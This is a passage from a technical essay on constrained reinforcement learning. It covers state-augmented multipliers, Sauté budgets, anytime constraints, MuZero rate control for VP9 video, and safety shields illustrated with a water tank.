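Neither experiment changed the environment after training, although a regulator should be useful when that happens. Suppose the door to R₁ starts to stick, so that half of the agent's attempts to enter fail and leave it at the base. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step would now spend only 20 percent of its time in R₁. The agent with running multipliers would also spend too little time in R₁ at first, but this would raise the multiplier. The agent would then stay longer after each successful entry until the average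 was back at a third, without being told about the door.

This works only while the limits remain achievable. If the door to R₁ jams completely, the multipliers for both regions eventually rise together while the agent stands at the base trying the door, so R₂ goes unvisited too. Control engineers call this kind of unchecked growth windup. The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, which rules windup out.

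*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to a simulated power grid, where up to 1,000 agents schedule their electricity use and share one limit on grid capacity. Each agent trains alone on its own state and the multiplier. In operation, neighbouring agents exchange their multipliers until the values roughly match. The agents then met demand within the grid's capacity, at a cost within 0.2 percent of a central controller's. Without the exchange, they stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely.

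Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their limit allows momentary spikes as long as the average holds. The patrol has the same weakness. A guard who ignores R₂ for a million steps and then makes up the time still meets the limit, and the theorem does not bound how long such a gap can last.

### A budget that runs down

Another approach is to show the agent how much of its budget is left. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start a counter at the limit d and subtract the cost of each step. The agent earns its normal reward until the counter falls below zero, after which every step brings an infinite penalty. They prove that any policy that avoids the infinite penalty is safe in every run, not just on average, and that the best such policy solves the constrained problem. Once the counter is part of what the agent observes, the problem has no separate limit, so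 ordinary algorithms can solve it.

In practice the penalty has to be a finite number. In a task with a double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training. In the same task, methods that limit the average cost met the limit by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so individual runs varied widely. The PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues made training steadier in their tests, but its final results were similar to those of the ordinary multiplier, because it too limits only the average.

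Removing the counter from the double-pendulum agent's inputs but keeping the penalty made the agent overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and performed worse, because its inputs no longer showed how much of the budget was already gone. In a simpler pendulum task that always began near the same position, removing the counter did little harm, because every run had used about the same amount by any given moment.

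As with Moghimi and Ávila Pires's robots, an operator can change the budget without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent on random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested it on budgets of 40 and 80. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and in Safety Gym a few runs of the trained agents still exceeded the budget.

The counter and the multiplier record much the same thing, how the costs so far compare with an allowance, but they allow different corrections. A patrolling agent can make up a deficit later. An agent with a budget for each run can't recover money it has already spent, so it can only spend the rest more carefully, and the counter resets for the next run.

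Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that agents often need the counter under an average limit as well. Their example is a robot with two safe paths that cross inside a hazardous area. Switching paths at the crossing exceeds the budget, so the robot must remember which path it came in on. This is right if the limit applies to every run, but under an average limit some memoryless random policy always has the same expected totals as a policy that uses the counter, as shown earlier with occupancy measures. Any benefit from the counter must then come from easier learning.

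### Limits that the agent may never exceed

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies the strictest budget, in which the running total of costs may not exceed the limit at any time in any run. This differs from a limit on the final total when costs can be negative. For example, a car that refuels on the way can burn more than one tank of fuel over a journey, but at no point can it burn more than it has left.

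As with the earlier limit on bumps in each run, the agent has to remember its costs so far. Without that record, it must refuse any reward whose cost might take it over the limit.

McMahan and Zhu turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by adding the total cost so far to the state and deleting every action that could push that total over the budget. The agent then maximizes reward over the permitted actions, and the best policy for doing so also solves the original problem. That policy can be deterministic, whereas a limit on average cost may require a randomized one.

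A linear program efficiently solves a problem with an average limit, but finding the best policy under a budget that must never be exceeded is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case. Suppose each step offers the agent one item to take or leave, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The best policy is then the best way to fill the knapsack. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard.

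The difficulty comes from how many different totals the agent may have to remember. If each of 100 steps has a whole-number cost from 0 to 10, there are at most 1,001 totals, and the method is fast. If every cost is an arbitrary decimal, 15 items have 32,768 possible combinations. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on such a problem.

Rounding the totals down to a coarser grid makes the problem much easier to solve. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best strict policy, but it may overspend by up to a chosen percentage. When up to 10 percent overspending was allowed, problems of 100 steps took about two seconds. A designer who can't accept any overspending can apply the same method to a slightly smaller budget. In tests of up to 50 steps, this reduced the reward only slightly, although the theory doesn't guarantee that the loss will always be small.

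When a limit applies to an average, the total so far doesn't determine how much more the agent may use, because the amount allowed after one outcome depends on what it would have used after the others. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) has the agent choose a budget for each possible next state along with its action. If it may use 5 more units on average and a fair coin toss comes next, it can allot 2 units to heads and 8 to tails. This resembles how Chong and colleagues revised a limit during a run. Choosing budgets this way turns even an average limit into a rule about which actions are available at each step, and an efficient algorithm can solve the resulting problem if the agent is allowed to exceed the limit by a small margin.

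### A price written into the reward

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply the idea to an agent that learns during one long run without ever restarting. They add the running total of violation, z, to the state. A surplus lowers z and a shortfall raises it. The reward for a step that moves the total from z to z′ is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

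where Φ is zero for a negative total, rises as Λz²/(2W) up to z = W, and then continues as a straight line with slope Λ. The constants Λ and W set how steep the penalty can become and how soon.

The slope of Φ acts as the multiplier. With Λ = 4 and W = 100, one more unit of violation reduces the reward by about 1 when total violation is 25, about 2 when it is 50, and 4 once it is above 100. The penalty per unit therefore rises with accumulated violation, as in integral control, but the reward function never changes. When the rewards are summed over a whole run, the Φ terms cancel in pairs and leave only the penalty on the final total.

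This fixed reward made the mathematics easier, because a changing multiplier keeps altering the values the agent is trying to learn. Yu and colleagues prove that the total violation and the total reward lost to learning both grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long has about ten times the total violation, or a tenth as much per step. In a test of 32,000 steps, their method had less violation and lost less reward than a recent method with an adjusted multiplier. But their method needs a finite set of states and advance knowledge of the rewards and costs, and doubling the run length multiplies the computation by almost six.

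Unlike the patrolling agent, this one can build up an unbounded surplus. If it has stayed well within the limit for a long time, z is far below zero, and it can break the limit for a while without penalty.

### Whether this is regulation or reward

The table puts the four questions to the three kinds of record.

| Question | Running multipliers | Remaining budget | Running total with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
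| No credit beyond the limit? | Yes, once the multiplier is zero | Yes, unspent budget earns nothing | Not directly, but a surplus pays for later violations |
| Corrected in operation? | Yes, the agent repays deficits | Partly, the agent can only economize | Yes, and learning continues too |
| Can reward buy a violation? | For a time | Not with an infinite penalty or deleted actions | For a time |
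| Would a fixed reward do the same? | Not on the original states | Yes, with the counter in the state | Yes, with the total in the state |

In the patrol example, a higher reward at the base can outweigh the limits only for a time. If each step there earned 100 instead of 1, the multiplier would have to reach 100 before the agent settled in a region. The multiplier grows by 0.05 per missing step, so the agent would be 2,000 steps behind by then instead of 20. The delay would still end, because the deficit keeps growing until it outweighs any fixed reward.

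The last row gives defenders of reward a good reply to the earlier sections. No fixed reward on the original states solves the patrol, but that may only be because those states leave out something the agent needs to know. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) develops this reply furthest. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes runs that exceed the limit. An infinite penalty is equivalent to requiring every run to stay within the limit, and variants of the penalty correspond to limits on the chance of a violation or on its expected size. The result is weaker for the ordinary limit on average cost, where a large enough penalty guarantees that the agent meets the limit but may make the policy more cautious than necessary.

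The reply is correct about training, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe as a conventional reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm that solves it works without any limits. The reply proves less about reward in general, since a state that contained the whole history would let a designer reward almost any behaviour. The patrolling agent also does more than maximize a reward on the larger state. Its policy is trained as if each set of multipliers were permanent, and a separate feedback loop, which did not come from any reward, changes them in operation.

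That loop does the regulating, and it depends on a working sensor. If the sensor for R₁ fails and always reads zero, the multiplier for R₁ keeps rising however long the agent stays there. The agent eventually moves into R₁ and never leaves, even though its policy and reward function haven't changed.

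## A video encoder that must meet a target bitrate

The patrolling agent had no deadline for making up lost time, but a video encoder must bring the file within its size limit by the last frame. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind trained for this job and that YouTube has used on part of its live traffic.

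### Choosing a setting for each frame

VP9 is a video compression format, and libvpx is a widely used open-source program that encodes it. The user gives libvpx a target bitrate, such as 512 kilobits per second (kbps). For each frame, its rate controller picks a quantization parameter, a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the encoder rounds the picture data. A lower number gives a more accurate picture but uses more bits.

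The choices depend on one another. The encoder predicts most frames from others, so extra bits for one frame can improve all the frames that refer to it. Bits used on a quiet first half are also unavailable if the second half is a sports highlight. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) count 256¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of settings for a clip of about five seconds in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*.

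Engineers have long handled this with hand-written rules, many of which use feedback. In its common two-pass mode, libvpx first scans the whole video for motion and detail. It then encodes frame by frame, compares the bits used with its estimate, and corrects later estimates. The libvpx developers had the same trouble as Boyd with the heater. Some corrections were too slow, and the feedback loop also made the settings swing between extremes.

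Mandhane and colleagues treat the task as a CMDP. The reward is the quality of the finished video, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared error falls. The cost is the final bitrate, which must not exceed the target. Since more bits usually improve quality, the best encoding has a bitrate close to the target, so the upper limit works much like a set point.

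### Why one price does not suit every video

The usual approach would penalize each bit and adjust the penalty during training, but the right penalty differs for each video and target. Quality rises more slowly as the bitrate grows, so an agent with a fixed penalty adds bits until the quality gained from another bit no longer exceeds the penalty. In an invented example, a penalty of 0.005 decibels per kbps might lead to 300 kbps for a person talking and 1,200 kbps for a football match, whatever target the user had set.

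Mandhane and colleagues tried an agent with a multiplier like that of Tessler and colleagues, but it was hard to tune. The version they evaluated exceeded the target bitrate by more than 5 percent in a quarter of cases and came within 5 percent of it in fewer than 1 percent of cases. A single multiplier value that was too low for some videos and too high for the rest would produce this pattern, but poor tuning could too.

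Ho, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *A Dual-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework*, found a similar problem with a fixed penalty weight for missing the target. Compared with x265, an encoder for another format, the fixed-weight agent needed 20 percent fewer bits for the same quality on one slow video but 7 percent more on a basketball drill. Their agent learned to reduce the bitrate error whenever it had gone over budget, and to improve quality otherwise. It saved bits on all nine test videos, averaging 14.7 percent, while the fixed-weight agent averaged 7.6 percent. The two agents also behaved differently once the budget had run out, so the weight may not explain the whole difference.

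A one-sided penalty avoids the need for a separate price for each video. Mao and colleagues scored encodings by

PSNR − λ max(0, bitrate − target),

with λ = 0.02. Below the target there is no penalty. Above it, each extra kbps costs 0.02 decibels but buys only about 0.005, the average that Mandhane and colleagues give for their training videos. For most videos the best score is therefore at the target itself, and λ only has to be steep enough. When Mao and colleagues searched for the best settings for one video at a time, the bitrate always ended up close to the target. Mandhane and colleagues did not test their agent with such a penalty, so their comparison is evidence against a single multiplier, not against fixed rewards in general.

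### Winning and losing against past results

Mandhane and colleagues used self-competition, in which the agent is trained to beat its own past results. They combined it with MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had mastered chess, Go and Atari games by learning a model of each game and searching through possible moves.

For each pair of video and target, the training system keeps a running average of the agent's quality and overshoot (the bitrate minus the target). It compares every new encoding with this record. If either is over the target, the one with less overshoot wins. If both are within the target, the one with higher quality wins. The agent receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

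The following comparisons use invented numbers and a target of 500 kbps:

| Past average | New encoding | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 520 kbps, 38.0 dB | 510 kbps, 37.0 dB | Win: less overshoot |
| 520 kbps, 38.0 dB | 530 kbps, 40.0 dB | Loss: more overshoot |
| 490 kbps, 37.6 dB | 499 kbps, 37.9 dB | Win: higher quality |
| 490 kbps, 37.6 dB | 450 kbps, 37.5 dB | Loss: lower quality |
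| 490 kbps, 37.6 dB | 501 kbps, 42.0 dB | Loss: over the target |

No fixed penalty applied to every kbps gives all these results. The encoding at 530 kbps loses only if the penalty is above 0.2 decibels per kbps, and the one at 499 kbps wins only if it is below about 0.03. However, a one-sided penalty of 5 decibels per kbps would reproduce the whole table.

The standard rises as the agent improves. In the published procedure, the newest encoding gets 90 percent of the weight in the average. After the win at 499 kbps, the average past quality rises from 37.6 to 37.87 decibels, so an encoding with 37.8 decibels, which would have won before, now loses. The reward changes during learning, as it does for convex MDPs. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Fu and colleagues (2018) had already scored an agent against its own recent results, but without a limit like the target bitrate.

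The order of comparison resembles a lexicographic order that puts safety before reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that learn such orders directly and applied them to safety limits. With self-competition, though, lowering the bitrate below the target earns no further credit.

The agent can't be sure of the final size while it is still encoding, so it maximizes its chance of winning. Suppose its past average is within the target. A cautious plan never goes over the target and wins 60 percent of the time, while a bolder plan goes over 10 percent of the time and wins 70 percent. The agent prefers the bolder plan because the penalty for going over is no larger than the penalty for a slight drop in quality.

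Mandhane and colleagues note that their reward equals a Lagrangian with a multiplier of 1, provided the past averages are part of the state. So a fixed weight remains, but it weighs the chance of exceeding the target bitrate against the chance of better quality, rather than kilobits against decibels. In practice the agent doesn't observe the averages and has to judge from the video what it would take to win.

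### Bits saved and targets met

Mandhane and colleagues trained the agent on 20,000 short clips with targets from 256 to 768 kbps. They evaluated it at nine targets on each of 3,062 other five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos. To save time, they skipped MuZero's search and used the setting the trained network rated most probable for each frame. The table compares the agent with libvpx's rate controller. Results for the agents are averages over five training runs.

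| Rate controller | Bitrate saved at equal PSNR | Over target | More than 5% over | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | baseline | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Self-competition | 4.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| Self-competition with a bonus for smaller files | 6.3% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

The paper's headline saving of 6.28 percent comes from the agent with the bonus. For this agent, Mandhane and colleagues replaced PSNR in the comparison with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot, so each kbps below the target adds 0.005 decibels to the score. This brings back a fixed weight and rewards the agent for using less bitrate than the limit allows. The agent without the bonus saved less but came close to the target more often.

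Both agents exceeded the target much less often than libvpx, but still did so in roughly one in five or six cases. Mandhane and colleagues consider small overshoots acceptable in practice. The savings fell to 0.5 percent without the bonus and 1.9 percent with it when quality was measured with VMAF, which is designed to match human perception.

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4 percent on YouTube's live traffic. According to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), the company later saved more bits by extending the work to how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references.

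### Reacting to the bits already spent

The trained agent can correct itself and, unlike a thermostat, plan ahead. It receives the first-pass statistics for the whole video, the size and quality of every frame so far, and the fraction of the budget already used. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx ran out of bits and encoded the last frames badly, whereas the agent had saved some of its budget over the first 140 frames.

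The agent can also choose coarser settings after a frame turns out larger than expected. Mandhane and colleagues didn't test the effect of this feedback separately, for example by hiding from the agent the fraction of the bit budget used, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from feedback rather than planning.

The earlier work by Mao and colleagues suggests that observing the bit budget is not enough to meet it. Their network also observed the bits already used, but it met the target on only a little over half the videos. They believe that a bad choice could put the network in an unfamiliar situation, where it made systematic errors and had difficulty recovering.

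They therefore added an explicit controller. It has a lower and an upper bound on the total bits used at each point in the video, and the bounds narrow toward the end. It shifts the network's choice only when the total is outside these bounds, and in proportion to the deviation. In one video the total fell below the lower bound at step 9, and the controller kept choosing finer settings until step 115. The final bitrate was within 2 percent of the target, compared with 24 percent without the controller. Across the test videos, the controller made the bitrate much more accurate but the encoding slightly less efficient, because it overrode some good choices.

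Mao and colleagues' network learned by imitating good sequences of settings, so it was never trained to recover from its own mistakes. The MuZero agent trained on 400 million frames that it had encoded itself, which may be why it did well without a separate controller.

### Later work on self-competition and rate control

Self-competition needs a record for every video and target, so the amount of training data grows with both. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, that a single past score gives an agent little information about how to improve. Their agent instead plans against the moves of an earlier version of itself. On route planning and job scheduling, it used half as much search and still beat the alternatives they tested, including ones that compete with a past score. These tasks had no separate limit like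 the bitrate, so the result doesn't show that the method would handle one better.

More recent research on rate control deals mainly with neural codecs, in which neural networks do the compression. Cong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness*, also start from a CMDP but train on a weighted sum. The reward for each frame is

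−(δD + η |R_rem| / R_tar),

where D is the distortion, R_rem the remaining budget and R_tar the target. They update the weights δ and η periodically during training and make η large for the last frame. Because of the absolute value, unspent bits count against the agent just as overspent bits do, so the target is a set point and not only an upper limit. The average error was 1.2 percent, but it rose to 3.9 percent on a 360-degree video with far more motion than the training videos.

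Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Rate Control for Learned Video Compression*, instead put a classical controller back into operation. Their codec has a quality weight q, and raising it uses more bits. After each frame the controller computes e, the logarithm of the actual bits divided by the target bits, adds it to a running store I, and updates

q ← q × exp(−(k_P e + k_I I)),

where k_P and k_I are gains. Since each update multiplies the previous q, even the term with e accumulates over time, as the heater's store did. Limits on I prevent windup, and Xu and colleagues left out a derivative term because frame sizes fluctuate too much.

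A small neural network then adjusts q within narrow bounds to divide the bits better among frames. With the controller alone, the average error was about 2.9 percent on both codecs tested. The network lowered it to between 2.1 and 2.2 percent and saved about 5 percent of the bitrate at equal quality. Cong and colleagues report an error of about 1.5 percent on one of these codecs, but under different test conditions.

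### The four questions

The agent trained by plain self-competition gets no credit for a file smaller than the target. The agent with the bonus does.

Once deployed, the agent can correct its errors within a video but not from one video to the next, because the record of past results exists only in training and each video starts with a new budget. If people began to upload a kind of video on which the agent overshoots by 3 percent, it would keep overshooting until someone retrained it. Xu and colleagues' controller would respond during each video, since it acts on the measured error whatever the content.

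If the agent knows that an encoding will exceed the target bitrate, higher quality can't make up for it. But a better chance of higher quality can justify some risk of exceeding the target. If the past average is within the target, every overshoot counts as the same loss, so an agent that is certain to go over has no reason to keep the excess small.

A fixed reward could probably produce much the same behaviour. The agent already observes the target and the bits spent, so PSNR minus a steep penalty for exceeding the target expresses nearly the same goal. Self-competition has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose the penalty and a win counts equally on easy and hard videos.

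## A water tank guarded by a shield

The video agent could still risk exceeding its target for a better chance of a sharper picture. A shield is a separate component that prevents such choices by blocking or replacing any action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that proves systems correct, and illustrated it with a hot-water tank.

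The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know. The agent controls the valve and must learn to save energy.

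So the designer knows how the tank can fail but not how to run it cheaply. The shield is based on what the designer knows, and the agent learns to run the tank cheaply through reinforcement learning.

### From a written rule to a game

The first step is to write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the tank has four parts, and all of them must hold:

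- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
- G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The third part requires the valve, once it closes, to stay closed for at least three steps, counting the first closed step. The fourth part likewise requires the valve, once it opens, to stay open for at least three steps.

Shields work for safety rules, which are rules where any violation shows up within a finite number of steps and can't be undone later. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but a limit on a long-run average, like the patrolling agent's, is not, because later steps can always make up for earlier ones.

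The second step is to build a coarse model of the tank. In the model, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and fall by 0 to 1 litre per second with the valve closed. The model contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. It must include all behaviour that occurs in the real tank, but it may also include behaviour that never does.

The third step turns the rule and the model into a two-player game. One player sets the valve, and an imagined opponent picks any flows the model permits. The valve player loses if the rule is ever broken. For this tank the game has 602 states, which matches 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds), plus one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour outside the model.

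The last step is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the valve player can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside this region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the agent never gets stuck.

### A ten-litre tank by hand

A smaller tank shows why the shield has to act early. Suppose the flows and the valve rule stay the same, but the tank holds only 10 litres and we count in whole litres, so levels 1 to 9 are safe. We can find the winning region by crossing out lost states, starting with those closest to failure.

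If the valve has to stay open for at least one more second, the shield can't guarantee safety at a level of 8 or 9, because the water could reach 10. If the valve has to stay closed for at least one more second, the shield can't guarantee safety at a level of 1, because the tank could run dry.

If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, we also cross out 6 and 7, because a second later the level could be 8 or 9 with another second to go, and we have already crossed out those states. Similarly, we cross out a level of 2 if the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds.

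No other states are lost, but some actions now lead to lost states. Opening the valve at 4 litres could bring the level to 6 with two seconds still to run, so the shield blocks it. Closing the valve at 3 litres could bring the level to 2 with two seconds to run, so the shield blocks that too. When the valve has held its position for three seconds and may move again, the permitted actions are:

| Level (litres) | Valve is open | Valve is closed |
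|---|---|---|
| 1 | must stay open | must open |
| 2–3 | must stay open | either |
| 4–7 | either | must stay closed |
| 8–9 | must close | must stay closed |

At 4 litres the tank is less than half full, but opening the valve is already too dangerous. A device that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at up to 7 litres, and by the time it detected the danger, the valve could no longer close.

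The upper threshold is always six litres below the highest safe level, because the valve stays open for three seconds and can add 2 litres each second. In the 100-litre tank it is therefore 93 litres, and the lower threshold stays at 4. Alshiekh and colleagues give these thresholds for their shield.

The same procedure can show that a rule is impossible to guarantee. In a 7-litre tank, opening the valve at a level of 1 could make the tank overflow, and leaving it closed could run the tank dry. Working backwards, the procedure crosses out every state, so the designer would learn before any training that this tank needs a faster valve.

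### Before or after the agent

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide how to reward the agent's original proposal. Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The designer can punish the proposal or give it the reward that followed from keeping the valve closed. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. Punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the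 first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from a single step.

For the water tank, they computed a shield that replaces unsafe actions in less than a second. They made energy use depend on the water level, with several local minima, so that an agent could settle on a mediocre level. They then trained agents with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. All the agents learned an optimal policy, but the shielded ones learned it much sooner.

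The other experiments gave similar results:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One world also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. With one it never crashed, and it learned faster.
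- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface early without having rescued a diver. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.

These tests are small, and the grid-world shields used exact models of their worlds. But the tests show that a strict limit need not slow learning, and can speed it up by preventing the agent's worst mistakes.

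### A thermostat and a shield compared

Unlike a proportional heater, which responds to a small error with a small correction, the tank's shield has no set point and no graded response. While the valve is closed, the shield lets the agent wait at 20 litres or at 93, and at 94 it forbids opening the valve. If energy use is lowest at 92 litres, the agent will keep the water there, near the threshold.

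Ashby's homeostat also kept its wiring unchanged while its variables stayed within their limits, but it rewired itself only after a variable crossed a limit, and it needed no model. A shield acts before a limit is crossed, which requires someone to have worked out in advance where each action might lead.

Engineers have related devices for systems that move continuously. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, distinguish filters that only stop a system from leaving its safe set from filters based on control barrier functions, which slow it down as it approaches the edge. For the upper limit of the tank, a barrier function could be the remaining room, h = 100 − level. The filter then requires

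dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the level may rise by at most α(100 − level) litres per second. With α = 0.1, this is 5 litres per second at a level of 50, 1 litre at 90 and 0.1 litres at 99. The correction grows gradually, as a thermostat's does, though only on the way toward the limit. It also needs a valve that can open partway.

A safety layer similarly corrects the output of a policy network. It replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a simple model predicts will keep within the limit.

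Lyapunov functions bring back the set point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and a filter can require

dV/dt + αV ≤ 0,

which makes V shrink by at least a fixed proportion each second. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, trained a neural network to supply such a function for a simulated robot arm that follows a set path while carrying a load. A learned policy adds its own corrections to a conventional controller, and the filter changes the resulting torques τ just enough to satisfy the condition:

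τ − b · max(0, b·τ − c) / ‖b‖²,

where b measures how strongly each torque affects V, and c is the largest value of b·τ that the condition permits. With a single motor, b = 2, c = 6 and a proposed torque of 5, the product b·τ is 10. The excess of 4 lowers the torque by 2, to 3, and b·τ is then exactly 6.

With a load of 0.4 kilograms, at the centre of the training range, this arrangement reduced the tracking error by 41 percent under normal friction and 24 percent under heavy friction, compared with the conventional controller alone. At most other loads it did worse than that controller. With no load and normal friction, its average error was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the conventional controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to the division by ‖b‖². For example, with one motor and b = 0.01, an excess of 0.04 changes the torque by 4. Their stability proof didn't prevent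 this failure because it assumes exact arithmetic and a condition on the arm's own motion that has to be checked.

### When no action is certainly safe

The tank's shield blocks an action if any possible outcome is bad. In many tasks this would block everything. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, studied a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which the other snake may turn into almost any corridor. For each corridor open to the agent, their program computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision over the next 15 steps. The shield permits a corridor if

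δ × its risk ≤ the lowest risk of any corridor,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. A fixed cap of, say, 1 percent could leave it with no move at all, whereas a relative cap always permits the safest one.

The program computes these risks while the snake is travelling along its current corridor. Computing them for up to 17 steps ahead takes less than a second. After training, the shielded agent won about 96 percent of its games, and the unshielded agent won about 54 percent.

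However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a relative cap at each step doesn't limit the total risk. In a longer version of their example, an agent passes 20 junctions, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that ends in disaster 10 percent of the time, and then faces an unavoidable final risk of 10 percent. At every junction the lowest possible risk is 10 percent. Taking one shortcut and being careful afterwards raises the risk to 19 percent, less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut. An agent that takes all 20 shortcuts meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89 percent.

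Heck and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond one design. Ideally, a shield would make every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. A shield can do both if the tolerated risk is zero, but when the tolerated risk is strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can.

The proof uses a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On each side, one action is safe and the other is certain to fail, and the tolerated risk is 50 percent. An agent that fails on only one side is within the limit, but one that fails on both sides is not. So when the agent is on the left and about to fail, whether the shield should intervene depends on what the agent would have done on the right. Limits on averages have the same difficulty, which disappears only when the limit tolerates no risk.

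One solution is for the agent to declare its plans. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields for which the agent chooses an action and divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. Before the coin toss, it could assign a risk of 100 percent to the left and 0 percent to the right, which averages 50 percent. The shield would then permit the failing action on the left and block it on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that these shields allow only safe policies, and that no safe policy they exclude can earn noticeably more than the best one they allow. Heck and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it concerns shields that observe only what the agent does.

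### A guarantee only as good as the model

One objection to shielding is that its proofs apply to a model, not to the real system. If the pump in the tank could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The original construction adds to the problem by counting any behaviour outside the model as a win for the valve player, since no shield can guarantee safety in a system that nobody described. Once the water has risen faster than the model allows, the shield therefore permits every action. A thermostat needs no such model, because it responds to the error whatever the cause.

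Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main drawback of their method, but consider it unavoidable because without one there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe before trying them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the expertise needed to build such models as one reason few practitioners use shields, and offers software and ready-made grid worlds to make shielding easier.

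Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a stronger reply by building the uncertainty into the shield. Suppose a robot has tried a manoeuvre 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the chance of a slip is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends to 3.6 percent. Their shield uses the worst value in each interval. They tested it on simulations of media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When data were scarce, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level, though their agents earned high rewards. Shields built from the worst values met it every time, but their agents earned less reward until more data arrived. In one version of Pacman, a small sample left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement.

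A designer could also keep improving the model while the system is running, which would give the shield some of the feedback it lacks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that is updated as new data come in. But learning about a blocked action may require trying it, so improving the model can make the system somewhat less safe.

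Heck and colleagues show that a shield can safely become more permissive between runs but not always within one. In the coin example, suppose each run starts with a shield that blocks failure on both sides. If the coin sends the agent left and it proposes to fail there, an update could permit this, because failing only on the left is within the limit. The same update rule would permit failure on the right when the coin sends the agent there, so the agent would fail in every run, although each shield is safe by itself.

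### Learners that lean on the shield

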